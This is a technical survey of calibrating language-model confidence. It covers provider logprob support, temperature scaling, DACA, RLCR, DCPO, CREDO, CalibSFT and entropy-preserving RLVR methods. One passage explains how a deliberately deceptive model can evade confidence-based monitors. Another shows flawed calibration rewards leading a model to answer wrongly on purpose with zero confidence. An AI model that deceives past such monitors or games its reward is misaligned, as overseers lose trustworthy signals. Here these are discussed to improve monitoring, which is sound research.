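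Even with reasoning off, access to token probabilities can be unreliable. Developers in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that several GPT-5 models returned the chosen token's probability but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. Also, the probabilities a model gives when it answers immediately don't measure its confidence when it reasons first.

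Google intentionally removed logprobs (token log probabilities) from Gemini 3 models, according to a reply to J_Kvt's post on its developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. Logprobs still worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, another developer reports using them with two Gemini 3 models until requests suddenly began to fail. A monitor that relies on logprobs can therefore stop working even if the team running it changes nothing.

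Liu lists Anthropic among the providers that expose token probabilities, but Anthropic's documentation contradicts this. The Chinese edition of its compatibility guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the field for these probabilities as always empty for requests in OpenAI's format. The English edition, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, says that the interface silently ignores most unsupported settings. A team that moves its monitor to Claude might get no error message, so the monitor should raise an alarm when the probabilities are missing.

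| Models | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
| Gemini 3.x | No |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No |

An outside team can't use scores based on hidden states, because they require a model that the team runs itself. It can use only agreement and stated confidence.

### Errors that confidence can't reveal

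Confidence can help reviewers find errors that the model is unsure of. On 500 grade-school math problems, Liu's model answered 84.4% correctly. Among the half of its answers with the lowest token entropy, 93.2% were correct. Reviewing the other half would have found 61 of the 78 errors, compared with about 39 for a random half. The remaining 17 errors were in the low-entropy half, where the model appeared as confident in them as in its correct answers.

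Those confident errors are more common where the model has learned something false. In 12 of 24 categories of questions about misconceptions, answers with lower token entropy were more likely to be wrong. Lowering the confidence threshold for alerts would not help, because it would flag fewer answers, and raising it would send more right answers to review before reaching the most confident errors.

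Deliberate deception is even harder to detect from a model's confidence. A model that tends consistently to give a particular false answer can score highly on both token probability and agreement, even if its activations contain the correct answer. Its stated confidence can be just as misleading, since it is part of the same output. An estimator trained on honest mistakes doesn't solve this, because it learns signs of uncertainty that a deliberate falsehood may not have.

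A probe trained on examples of deception could detect other signs, but it would be a different kind of monitor and need its own tests. A team should also review a random sample of high-confidence outputs. If 1% of them are deceptive, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, though reviewers would still have to recognize the deception.

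## Restoring calibration during or after reward training

A team with an overconfident model can correct the model's confidence after training, without changing the weights, or change the training so that the model learns to report more accurate confidence. Correcting it afterward takes far less compute and is easy to undo, so it makes sense to try that first.

### Temperature scaling

With a temperature $\tau$, an option with logit $z_i$ gets the probability

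$$q_i=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

A $\tau$ above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a $\tau$ below 1 sharpens them. The team chooses the $\tau$ that minimizes the average $-\log q$ for the correct option on questions with known answers.

Only one number, $\tau$, has to be fitted, but the fit can still be inaccurate if there are few labels. If a model gets 80 of 100 labeled questions right, the standard error of its accuracy is 4 percentage points, so the fitted confidence could easily be off by that much. With 400 labels, the standard error falls to 2 points. The questions should also resemble those the model will face in use, because the best $\tau$ can differ between subjects.

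If each answer has a single score with log-odds $s$, its new confidence is $\sigma(s/\tau)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This rises with $s$ for any positive $\tau$, so the answers stay in the same order. With more than two options, only the order of the options within a question is guaranteed to stay the same. Suppose one question has option probabilities of 0.52, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.16, and another has 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01. With $\tau=2$, the top probabilities become 0.38 and 0.44, so the second question now has the more confident answer. To keep the original order, a team can rescale the log-odds of the chosen answer alone.

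### Using the base model in place of labels

Labels are expensive in fields such as medicine. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace labels with the pretrained model's confidence, which is often well calibrated. Their method is disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA).

The simplest approach would be to run both models on unlabeled questions and choose the $\tau$ that brings the trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's. This makes the trained model underconfident, because the base model's confidence reflects how likely its own answers are to be right. Suppose the models disagree on 20 of 100 questions, and on those the base model is right 5 times and the trained model 11 times. If the base model is calibrated, its average confidence over all 100 questions is 6 points below the trained model's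 accuracy.

Disagreements also distort the fit. Suppose there are two options, and the trained model gives B a probability of 0.95 while the base model gives it 0.30. No temperature can push B below 0.50, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change which logit is larger. The closest match is therefore an infinite $\tau$, and every such question pulls the fitted value upward. (Luo and colleagues state this for any number of options $k$, whenever the base model gives the trained model's choice less than $1/k$. With three or more options that condition isn't sufficient. Trained logits of 1, 0.99 and 0 with base probabilities of 0.3, 0.7 and 0 have a finite best $\tau$.)

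DACA fits $\tau$ only on questions where both models choose the same answer. Luo and colleagues tested it on versions of Llama 3.1 8B from successive training stages, using multiple-choice medical questions:

| Training | ECE before | ECE after DACA | Brier score before | Brier score after DACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.9% | 4.6% | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| SFT, DPO | 25.1% | 5.4% | 0.282 | 0.212 |
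| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 25.2% | 6.0% | 0.282 | 0.212 |

After correction, the three models have almost the same Brier score. This suggests that DPO made the model more confident but mostly preserved how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and that RLVR then changed little. The result applies to questions the model answers directly. When the model reasons in writing first, the answer token is nearly certain whether the answer is right or wrong, so adjusting the temperature can do little to improve calibration.

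DACA also did about as well as temperature scaling with labels. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, DACA lowered the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7% to 8.6%, while scaling with labels lowered it to 9.7%. DACA had the lower ECE on three of the four models in the main comparison. But scaling with labels used only a small validation set for each subject, so it might do better than DACA when there are plenty of labels.

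The base model can come from another developer. With Gemma-3-12B as the reference, GPT-4o's ECE on the medical questions fell from 21.2% to 7.0%. The method requires token probabilities, which providers don't return for many newer models.

DACA assumes that a base model that is calibrated overall is also calibrated on the questions where the two models agree, which needn't be true. Suppose the base model has 70% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 70 right. The trained model agrees on 80 of them, and 66 of those shared answers are right. Accuracy on the shared answers is 82.5%, so fitting $\tau$ to 70% makes the trained model underconfident there. The team then applies the same $\tau$ to the other 20 questions, where the trained model may be right only half the time and so be overconfident. The two errors would partly cancel, but DACA doesn't ensure that they do.

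*DiCal* (2026), a successor to DACA, is designed to correct changes in how the model reaches its answers as well as changes in the answers. The paper reports an ECE of 2.9% on MMLU with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 7.8% for DACA and 10.8% without correction.

Luo and colleagues also report that after DACA, the answers above any fixed confidence threshold are more accurate. This is mostly because DACA lowers the confidence scores, so fewer answers clear the threshold. A team could get much the same result by raising the threshold on the original scores.

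### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, change the training instead. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons, answers, discusses its uncertainty and then states a confidence $q$. With $a=1$ for a right answer and $a=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=a-(q-a)^2.$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

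$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero only when $q=p$, so for any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence is accurate. That reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 0.3 earns 0.09 on average, while stating 1 earns −0.40. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0, which is never more than the average reward for an attempt with accurately stated confidence.

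Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with this reward and, for comparison, with a reward for correctness alone. They trained one pair of models on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed, and another pair on math.

| Training data | Test | Accuracy, correctness only → RLCR | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-paragraph questions | Same kind of question | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
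| | Six other datasets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Math | Math | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| | Five other datasets | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |

On the training task, RLCR greatly improved the calibration of the model's stated confidence and barely reduced accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks, its expected calibration error (ECE) was still above 0.2, which is too high for a threshold based on how harmful each kind of error is.

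The comparison somewhat favors RLCR, because the other models never practiced stating a confidence. But asking the correctness-only model to discuss its uncertainty first lowered its ECE on the multi-paragraph questions only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without that discussion, so most of the gain comes from the reward.

Using the average token probability of the correctness-only model's answer as a confidence score requires no further training, and it did surprisingly well on one test. On the multi-paragraph questions, its AUROC was 0.72, slightly above RLCR's 0.69. Its ECE was poor, at 0.36, but rescaling can correct that. On math and on unfamiliar tasks, it ranked answers less well than RLCR's stated confidence, so it is worth comparing the two before starting another training run.

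### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

RLCR's reward can favor deliberately wrong answers if it weights the squared error too heavily relative to correctness. If the squared error counts twice, a model that tries to answer and accurately states its probability $p$ of being correct gets an expected reward of $p(2p-1)$, which is negative below $p=0.5$. The model can do better by answering wrongly on purpose and stating a confidence of 0, which gives a reward of 0.

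Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards avoid this problem. Suppose that a right answer with stated confidence $c$ earns $f(c)$ and a wrong one earns $g(c)$. For accurate reporting to be the best choice at every $p$, the slope of the expected reward must be zero there:

$$p f'(p)+(1-p)g'(p)=0.$$

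The reward for an accurate report then grows with $p$ at the rate $f(p)-g(p)$, so a right answer must never earn less than a wrong one with the same stated confidence. For RLCR, $f(c)-g(c)=2c$, which only just meets this condition at $c=0$. Any heavier weight on the squared error violates the condition.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several rewards. These are its accuracies on multi-paragraph questions, some with sources removed:

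| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR's reward | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness, with squared error counted twice | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness, with a logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the faulty rewards, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell most, proportionally, on hard questions. Both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero on one math dataset, but doubling the squared error did little harm on another, so testing on a single dataset can miss a faulty reward.

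Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good training either. A model trained with one reward that met them, a mixture of squared-error and logarithmic scoring, had an accuracy of 33% on the easy part of the first math dataset, compared with 53% for a model rewarded only for correctness. The conditions describe which behavior earns the most reward, but training may not find that behavior.

RLHF has no answer key to put into such a formula, and its reward model may give higher scores to confident wording. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes stated confidence when training the reward model. The reward model can then learn to give higher scores to high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. How well this works depends on how often the preferred answer is correct.

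### Whether calibration costs accuracy

Damani and colleagues' proof seems to conflict with a result from Ma and colleagues. If correct responses tend to have higher confidence, a training step that improves accuracy also raises average confidence, by the covariance argument from earlier. Ma and colleagues prove that the gradients for accuracy and calibration therefore have a negative inner product when average confidence already exceeds accuracy, so a small step toward one goal works against the other.

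Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and has a confidence of 0.95 on right responses and 0.85 on wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.91, far above its accuracy of 0.60. Producing fewer of the 0.95 responses would lower the average, but it would also lower accuracy because those responses are right.

Both results can hold because Damani and colleagues describe the best possible final model, while Ma and colleagues describe a training step that starts from an overconfident model. A single model can still be best on both counts despite a conflict at the start of training. At RLCR's optimum, the model isn't overconfident, so the assumptions behind the conflict don't apply.

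The conflict also depends on how the calibration loss treats accuracy. The loss compares average confidence with average accuracy, but the gradient in the proof follows only the change in confidence. Raising accuracy closes the gap too. If the loss is the squared difference and the gradient includes both changes, the inner product becomes

$$2\,(\mathrm{Conf}-\mathrm{Acc})\,\bigl(\mathrm{Var}(R)-\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)\bigr).$$

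This can't be negative for an overconfident model, because the covariance can't exceed the variance when $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1. In the example, the variance is 0.24 and the covariance is 0.024, so a step toward accuracy also reduces the calibration error. The proof therefore applies to methods that treat accuracy as a fixed target, which RLCR does not do.

RLCR has a different problem. Its incentive to find right answers is weakest on hard questions, where the model's confidence should be low. If a right and a wrong response state the same confidence $q$, the correctness term rewards the right one by 1 more, and the squared error term adds $2q-1$ to that gap. The total gap is 1.8 at $q=0.9$ but only 0.2 at $q=0.1$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each question, which removes this effect if every response states the same confidence, but not if the confidences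 vary.

The experiments disagree about the size of the cost:

| Test | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, multi-paragraph questions | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues, math | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Ma and colleagues, math | 57.4% | 56.5% |
| Ma and colleagues, code | 51.4% | 48.2% |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, math | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, code | 58.1% | 55.3% |
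| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, math | 64.2% | 65.3% |
| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, general reasoning | 43.9% | 44.0% |

The loss in accuracy ranges from nothing to about 3 points, and accuracy fell in both tests on code. In Ma and colleagues' math test, the size of the loss depends heavily on the baseline. Their GRPO model scored 60.4% when it only had to answer, but 57.4% when it also stated a confidence, as the RLCR model does. Compared with the GRPO model stating a confidence, RLCR scored higher on three of the five benchmarks and lower on the two AIME sets. Those sets are small, so the losses are uncertain. They are also the hardest, where RLCR's incentive is weakest.

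### Separating the two rewards

Ma and colleagues propose DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), which rewards different parts of the response separately. The reasoning and answer get the usual GRPO advantage for correctness. The tokens that state the confidence get their own advantage, based on the reward

$$R_c=-\left|c-\bigl(\lambda\,\bar a+(1-\lambda)\,a\bigr)\right|,$$

where $\bar a$ is the share of right answers in the group. Using the group's share makes the target less noisy than a single 0 or 1, and the response's own result $a$ still allows different confidences within a question.

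On the five math benchmarks, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy, about the same as GRPO without stated confidence. Its ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the starting model, 0.372 for GRPO's stated confidence, and 0.139 for RLCR. DCPO's main advantage over RLCR in this test was therefore accuracy. When Ma and colleagues recombined the two rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258, which supports keeping the rewards separate.

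The separation covers the tokens, not the weights. Both rewards still update the same network, so one can affect the other indirectly.

As Tan and colleagues point out, the confidence reward is flawed because it uses absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model is right 30% of the time on a question and can't tell which responses are right. With $\lambda=0.5$ and a large group, the target is 0.15 for wrong responses and 0.65 for right ones. The average target is 0.30, but expected absolute error is lowest at the median, so stating a confidence of 0.15 earns the most reward on average. At 70% accuracy, the best confidence to state is 0.85. Ma and colleagues' proof that DCPO's confidence is optimal assumes a strictly proper rule, so it doesn't cover the reward they used.

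Later comparisons of DCPO and RLCR had mixed results. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, DCPO was at least as accurate as RLCR but had a higher ECE on both math (0.217 against 0.159) and code (0.153 against 0.075). In the *Pitfalls* paper, DCPO had a lower ECE than RLCR on math but was slightly less accurate.

### Training a probability directly

A model can also report confidence through the probability of its answer token, which Yaldiz and colleagues train directly. They train the answer token with a cross-entropy loss and the rest of the response with GRPO. The loss pushes the answer's probability toward 1 when the answer is right, and pushes all the options toward equal probability when it is wrong. Because the loss never favors an option other than the one the model chose, the answer stays consistent with the reasoning.

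| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, GRPO → new method | ECE, GRPO → new method |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (training task) | 83.8% → 82.4% | 14.8 → 10.6 |
| OpenBookQA (new dataset) | 94.4% → 95.6% | 4.9 → 1.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation (training task) | 88.8% → 88.5% | 10.7 → 7.1 |
| XSTest (new dataset) | 86.2% → 88.7% | 13.5 → 6.4 |

Some of the remaining error is built into the loss. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and there are $K$ options, the loss is lowest when the answer token has a probability of

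$$c=p+\frac{1-p}{K}.$$

With two options and $p=0.6$, the formula gives $c=0.8$. For an accuracy of 88.5% on OpenAI Moderation, which has two labels, it predicts that confidence will exceed accuracy by 5.8 points, and the measured ECE was 7.1. A team could recover $p$ with $p=(Kc-1)/(K-1)$, but only if training came close to the optimum. Fitting a correction on labeled examples is safer.

The method requires a fixed set of options. For open-ended math and code, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* introduces CREDO (Confidence REaDOut), which reserves two tokens, H and L, for reporting confidence. After the answer and a discussion of its uncertainty, CREDO computes

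$$c=\frac{\pi(H)}{\pi(H)+\pi(L)}=\sigma(z_H-z_L).$$

The model computes its confidence $c$ instead of sampling a number, so the same response always has the same confidence. The loss is the squared difference between $c$ and a mixture of the response's correctness and the group's accuracy. Because $c$ is a smooth function of the weights, training can follow the exact gradient of this loss, whereas training can only reward a sampled number after the model generates it.

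The mixture pulls confidence toward the model's average success rate on the question. If the model gets a question right half the time and one response has a 90% chance of being right, the ideal $c$ for that response is 0.73, with equal weights and groups of eight. CREDO therefore trades some accuracy in its confidence for less noisy training.

CREDO also gives more weight to surprising responses, such as confident errors, when it trains the model's answers. In one Qwen3-8B run, it reached 75.3% accuracy on math, with an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.933. Without the extra weight, accuracy was 72.1%. When tested on math, models trained on code had an ECE of 0.117 with CREDO and 0.170 with RLCR.

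The finer scale also gives a monitor more thresholds to choose from. On math, CREDO's scores allowed 372 distinct thresholds, compared with 15 for RLCR and 22 for DCPO. On code, half of DCPO's answers shared its highest confidence value, so no threshold could separate them.

A team that has already trained a model to state its confidence as a number can recover some of this detail without retraining. It can average the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the one the model wrote. For the GRPO model on math, this raised the AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864, while the ECE barely changed. This method requires access to the token probabilities of the confidence statement.

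### Pitfalls of stated confidence

The *Pitfalls* paper measures the spread of stated confidences before confidence training, using ten responses per math question from three models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and Olmo 3 7B). Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and even most wrong answers had high confidence.

Reinforcement learning has difficulty changing this because it learns only from the values that the model samples. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for that value, and $J$ the average reward over all values. The gradient for the logit of value $i$ is

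$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J).$$

Suppose the answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states either 0.95 or 0.30. If it states 0.30 once in a thousand responses, the gradient toward 0.30 is 0.0004. If it states 0.30 one time in five, the gradient is 0.068, about 160 times larger. At the once-in-a-thousand rate, with eight responses per question, 0.30 would appear in fewer than 1% of groups.

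The paper reports this pattern in Qwen3-8B trained with RLCR. The ECE fell during training, but the AUROC didn't improve. The resulting model was 39.1 points less accurate on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, an easier math set, yet its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. Training had brought the model's overall confidence closer to its accuracy, but that confidence still didn't distinguish hard questions from easy ones well enough.

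The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of SFT that teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. For each question, the researchers sample 50 responses and set each one's target confidence halfway between its correctness and the question's success rate. Because 61% of these targets are exactly 0 or 1, they then sample equally from all target values. The model learns to state its confidence on both right and wrong responses, but it learns to imitate the reasoning of only the right ones.

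| Qwen3-8B | ECE, math | AUROC, math | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 34.4% | 0.719 | 46.9% | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 14.2% | 0.799 | 25.5% | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 14.5% | 0.824 | 31.2% | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT and RLCR | 8.6% | 0.863 | 18.2% | 0.713 |
| DCPO only | 12.2% | 0.782 | 32.4% | 0.681 |
| CalibSFT and DCPO | 10.4% | 0.851 | 17.3% | 0.728 |

CalibSFT helped all five confidence-training methods in the study without lowering their average accuracy. When it was used alone, however, the model's confidence ranked answers less accurately on unfamiliar tasks than the starting model's did. Even the best combinations had an ECE above 17% on those tasks.

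### What a calibrated statement leaves unrepaired

A model can state its confidence accurately while giving the same answer in every sample, and RLCR's reward favors this. In the earlier case of 100 questions that look alike to the model, where A is right on 60 and B on 40, always answering A and stating a confidence of 0.6 earns an average reward of 0.36. Answering A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, with accurate confidence on each, earns 0.28.

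The best policy under RLCR therefore always answers A. A monitor that reads the stated confidence gets the correct 0.6, but ten samples all give the same answer, so the semantic entropy is zero. The token probability of A can also be close to 1. Repairing stated confidence doesn't necessarily repair a monitor based on semantic entropy or token probability.

The *Pitfalls* paper reports that adding CalibSFT also improved calibration for confidence measured by token probabilities or by voting among samples. But all the models compared had gone through confidence training, so the result doesn't show that these measures regained the calibration lost in earlier reward training.

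Repairs to token probabilities are just as narrow. Temperature scaling and DACA change how a team reads the probabilities but don't change which answers the model samples. Yaldiz and colleagues' method changes the answer token only after the reasoning has reached a conclusion, so it doesn't directly make the model consider other conclusions.

The March 2026 paper that discussed the incentive to guess, *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trains a model to give several answers in one response, each with a probability. In the example, the model could list A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, which would keep the second answer visible. Damani and colleagues found that on unfamiliar tasks, an RLCR model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers from separate responses often added up to more than 1. Listing the answers together could also help with this inconsistency. But a model can write the same list every time,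 so a team that relies on differences between samples still has to measure those differences.

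## Ordering the training stages and choosing safeguards

Most calibration repairs are fitted to a single checkpoint, and later training can undo them, so a team planning several stages has to decide their order before it starts. In the table, "tested" means someone ran the stages in that order and measured confidence afterward, and "inferred" means the case for or against the order comes from related experiments.

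| Order | Main risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reward, then RLVR | Wrong answers become too dominant for RLVR to correct | Inferred |
| RLVR, then self-reward | Samples agree too often to teach anything, and no later stage corrects errors | Inferred |
| Calibration training inside RLVR | Stated confidence stays on a few high values | Tested |
| Calibration training last | One more training stage to run | Tested, but with a different reward |

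### Self-reward before or after RLVR

A self-reward stage that comes before RLVR has to be short, because RLVR can use real answers to correct self-reward's mistakes only on questions the model still sometimes answers correctly. In the earlier example of repeated voting, four full updates cut the right answer's probability from 35% to 1.6%. This lowers the chance that at least one of eight samples is right from 97% to 12%, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group without a right answer.

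*Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes the nearest published sequence. The first stage rewards a model for filling in hidden steps of a worked solution and for putting shuffled steps back in order. The second stage is ordinary RLVR on final answers. The first reward compares the model's output with real text, so it doesn't amplify the model's own mistakes. This supports having a preparatory stage, but provides little evidence about one that rewards confidence.

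If self-reward comes after RLVR, the majority answer is right more often, but the samples also agree more often, and a unanimous vote provides no training signal. This order suits the narrower job of adapting a finished model to a small set of unlabeled questions. When He and colleagues ran majority voting on 40 competition problems, accuracy rose on those problems and on a second set, without a collapse. They started from a base model, though, so the result may not hold for a model that has been through RLVR.

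For a general training stage, self-reward first looks safer. Where the team has an answer key, it can skip self-reward and use RLVR.

### Calibration during RLVR or after it

The best evidence on this choice comes from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. It compares RLCR, which rewards correctness and accurate confidence together, with ReDoubt, which trains only the stated confidence of a model that has finished RLVR. It also tests each method with CalibSFT, the fine-tuning stage that teaches a model to use the whole confidence scale. All the runs start from Qwen3-8B.

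| Training | Math: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR only | 64.2% | 31.5% | 0.732 | 43.9% | 51.5% | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 14.5% | 0.824 | 44.0% | 31.2% | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 8.6% | 0.863 | 45.7% | 18.2% | 0.713 |
| RLVR, then ReDoubt | 65.6% | 16.9% | 0.811 | 43.7% | 24.0% | 0.699 |
| RLVR, CalibSFT, then ReDoubt | 67.6% | 14.3% | 0.870 | 45.6% | 18.9% | 0.739 |

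Calibrating with CalibSFT as the final training stage ranked answers slightly better than calibrating during RL, especially outside math, but gave a higher ECE on math. About 60% of that ECE came from underconfidence, which causes unnecessary reviews rather than missed errors. The better ranking matters more for a monitor, because a correction fitted on labeled answers can fix the scale afterward.

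The advantage is small, and the reward changed along with the order, because ReDoubt uses a logarithmic score and RLCR a squared error. Over three seeds, the AUROC of CalibSFT followed by RLCR had a standard deviation of 0.002 on math and 0.007 on other tasks. The gaps in the table are larger than that, but only RLCR and DCPO were repeated with other seeds.

The comparison does not include calibration training followed by ordinary RLVR. One reason to avoid that order is that RLVR alone raised ECE divided by the error rate from 0.84 to 0.88 on math and from 0.86 to 0.92 on other tasks, so the model became more overconfident for its level of accuracy.

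Calibrating last takes modest compute. The *Pitfalls* paper reports 8.8 GPU-hours for CalibSFT itself and 127 for 200 steps of RLCR. Sampling 50 responses per question for the CalibSFT targets took another 147 GPU-hours, or 32 with ten responses. The team should draw these samples from the RLVR checkpoint, because samples from before RLVR would make the confidence targets match the older model's success rate.

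### Screening a starting model

RLVR is expensive, and some starting models gain much more from it than others. He et al. propose a cheaper test, based on the fact that training on self-reward tends to collapse. They train each candidate with majority voting and record the step at which reward accuracy, the share of responses that get the reward an answer key would give, falls below 1%. By then, nearly all of the model's samples for nearly every question give the same wrong answer. A later collapse predicts a larger gain from RLVR.

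The researchers tried this on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. For comparison, they also gave each model one pass of RLVR with true answers over about 17,000 math problems and measured its improvement on AIME 2024. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the seven models failed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. Those runs took 662 steps and about 1.19 billion tokens in total, while RLVR on all seven models took 6.66 billion tokens, about 5.6 times as many.

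He and colleagues describe the correlation with RLVR gains as strong but give no coefficient. They also report that the collapse step predicted gains better than the difference between a model's success rate in 256 attempts and in one. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. The models also fall into two clusters, with three collapsing at step 22 or earlier and four at step 112 or later. The test can probably distinguish these groups, but there is much less evidence for choosing a model that lasts 172 steps over one that lasts 128.

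Model size may also skew the test. In the same paper, Qwen3-1.7B remained stable for longer than Qwen3-4B, and a 3B model remained stable for about 40 steps longer than the 8B model from the same family. A team that used the test to choose between sizes might pick the smaller model for the wrong reason. The settings also have to match, because updating on very small batches made one otherwise stable model collapse within 20 steps.

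The paper describes the test as needing no correct answers, but its formula for reward accuracy uses them. This hardly matters to a team about to run RLVR, because RLVR needs an answer key anyway.

### Preserving entropy during RLVR

Several methods try to stop RLVR from narrowing the model's choices, and the simplest is to raise the upper clipping limit. Rewarding a token lowers entropy if the token was already likely and raises it if the token was unlikely. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, found that the upper limit mostly blocks updates to unlikely tokens, so raising it allows more of the updates that increase entropy. Loosening the lower limit reduces entropy, because it lets training make unlikely tokens in wrong answers even less likely.

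Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, both from Cui and colleagues, act on the few tokens whose log-probability and advantage have the highest covariance. Clip-Cov leaves these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalizes changes to them. An entropy bonus adds $\alpha H$ to the training objective. The adaptive version applies the bonus only when entropy is below a target and adjusts $\alpha$ during training.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* tested all of these on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Unless otherwise noted, each method updated the model four times per batch of samples. The other tasks were programming and following instructions.

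| Method | Token entropy | Math accuracy | Math problems solved in 64 attempts | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 21.1% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% | 19.0% |
| Upper limit raised from 20% to 28% | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 18.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 19.5% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 19.2% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 18.0% |

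Every method preserved entropy, and none changed math accuracy by more than 1.5 points. The share of problems solved at least once in repeated attempts rose by 2.5 to 4.6 points, but accuracy on the other tasks fell by about 2 to 3 points. The model trained with the higher clipping limit had by far the highest entropy but solved fewer problems in 64 attempts than the one trained with Clip-Cov, so more entropy didn't mean more useful variety. Updating once per batch did nearly as well as the specialized methods and needs no new code.

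Clip-Cov's success doesn't confirm the covariance formula behind it. When Hao and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with the change in entropy during training, the correlation was between 0.00 and 0.05 for three models. Their own estimate, which also accounts for clipping and for the current entropy at each position, reached about 0.4. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* also found only weak correlations and suggests that the optimizer is the cause, because the theory assumes plain gradient steps and real training uses AdamW. Choosing tokens by covariance still helped. Dropping the same share of tokens at random from those with positive advantages left an entropy of only 0.058, and the model solved 73.1% of the problems in 64 attempts.

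#### Penalties, bonuses and curricula

An ordinary KL penalty restricts useful changes as well as harmful ones. Hao and colleagues leave it out, citing earlier findings of better performance and broader exploration without it. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) apply the penalty only to low-entropy tokens, and more strongly to those that also have high covariance.

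They combine this with a curriculum. Before training, they compute each question's semantic entropy by grouping the model's responses by final answer. The model then trains on the questions in stages, from low entropy to high, to avoid abrupt updates from hard questions early on. They report better reasoning than with other entropy methods on six benchmarks, using models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. However, the curriculum wrongly treats a question as easy if the model always gives the same wrong answer, because the semantic entropy is then zero. A team with an answer key can sort by success rate instead.

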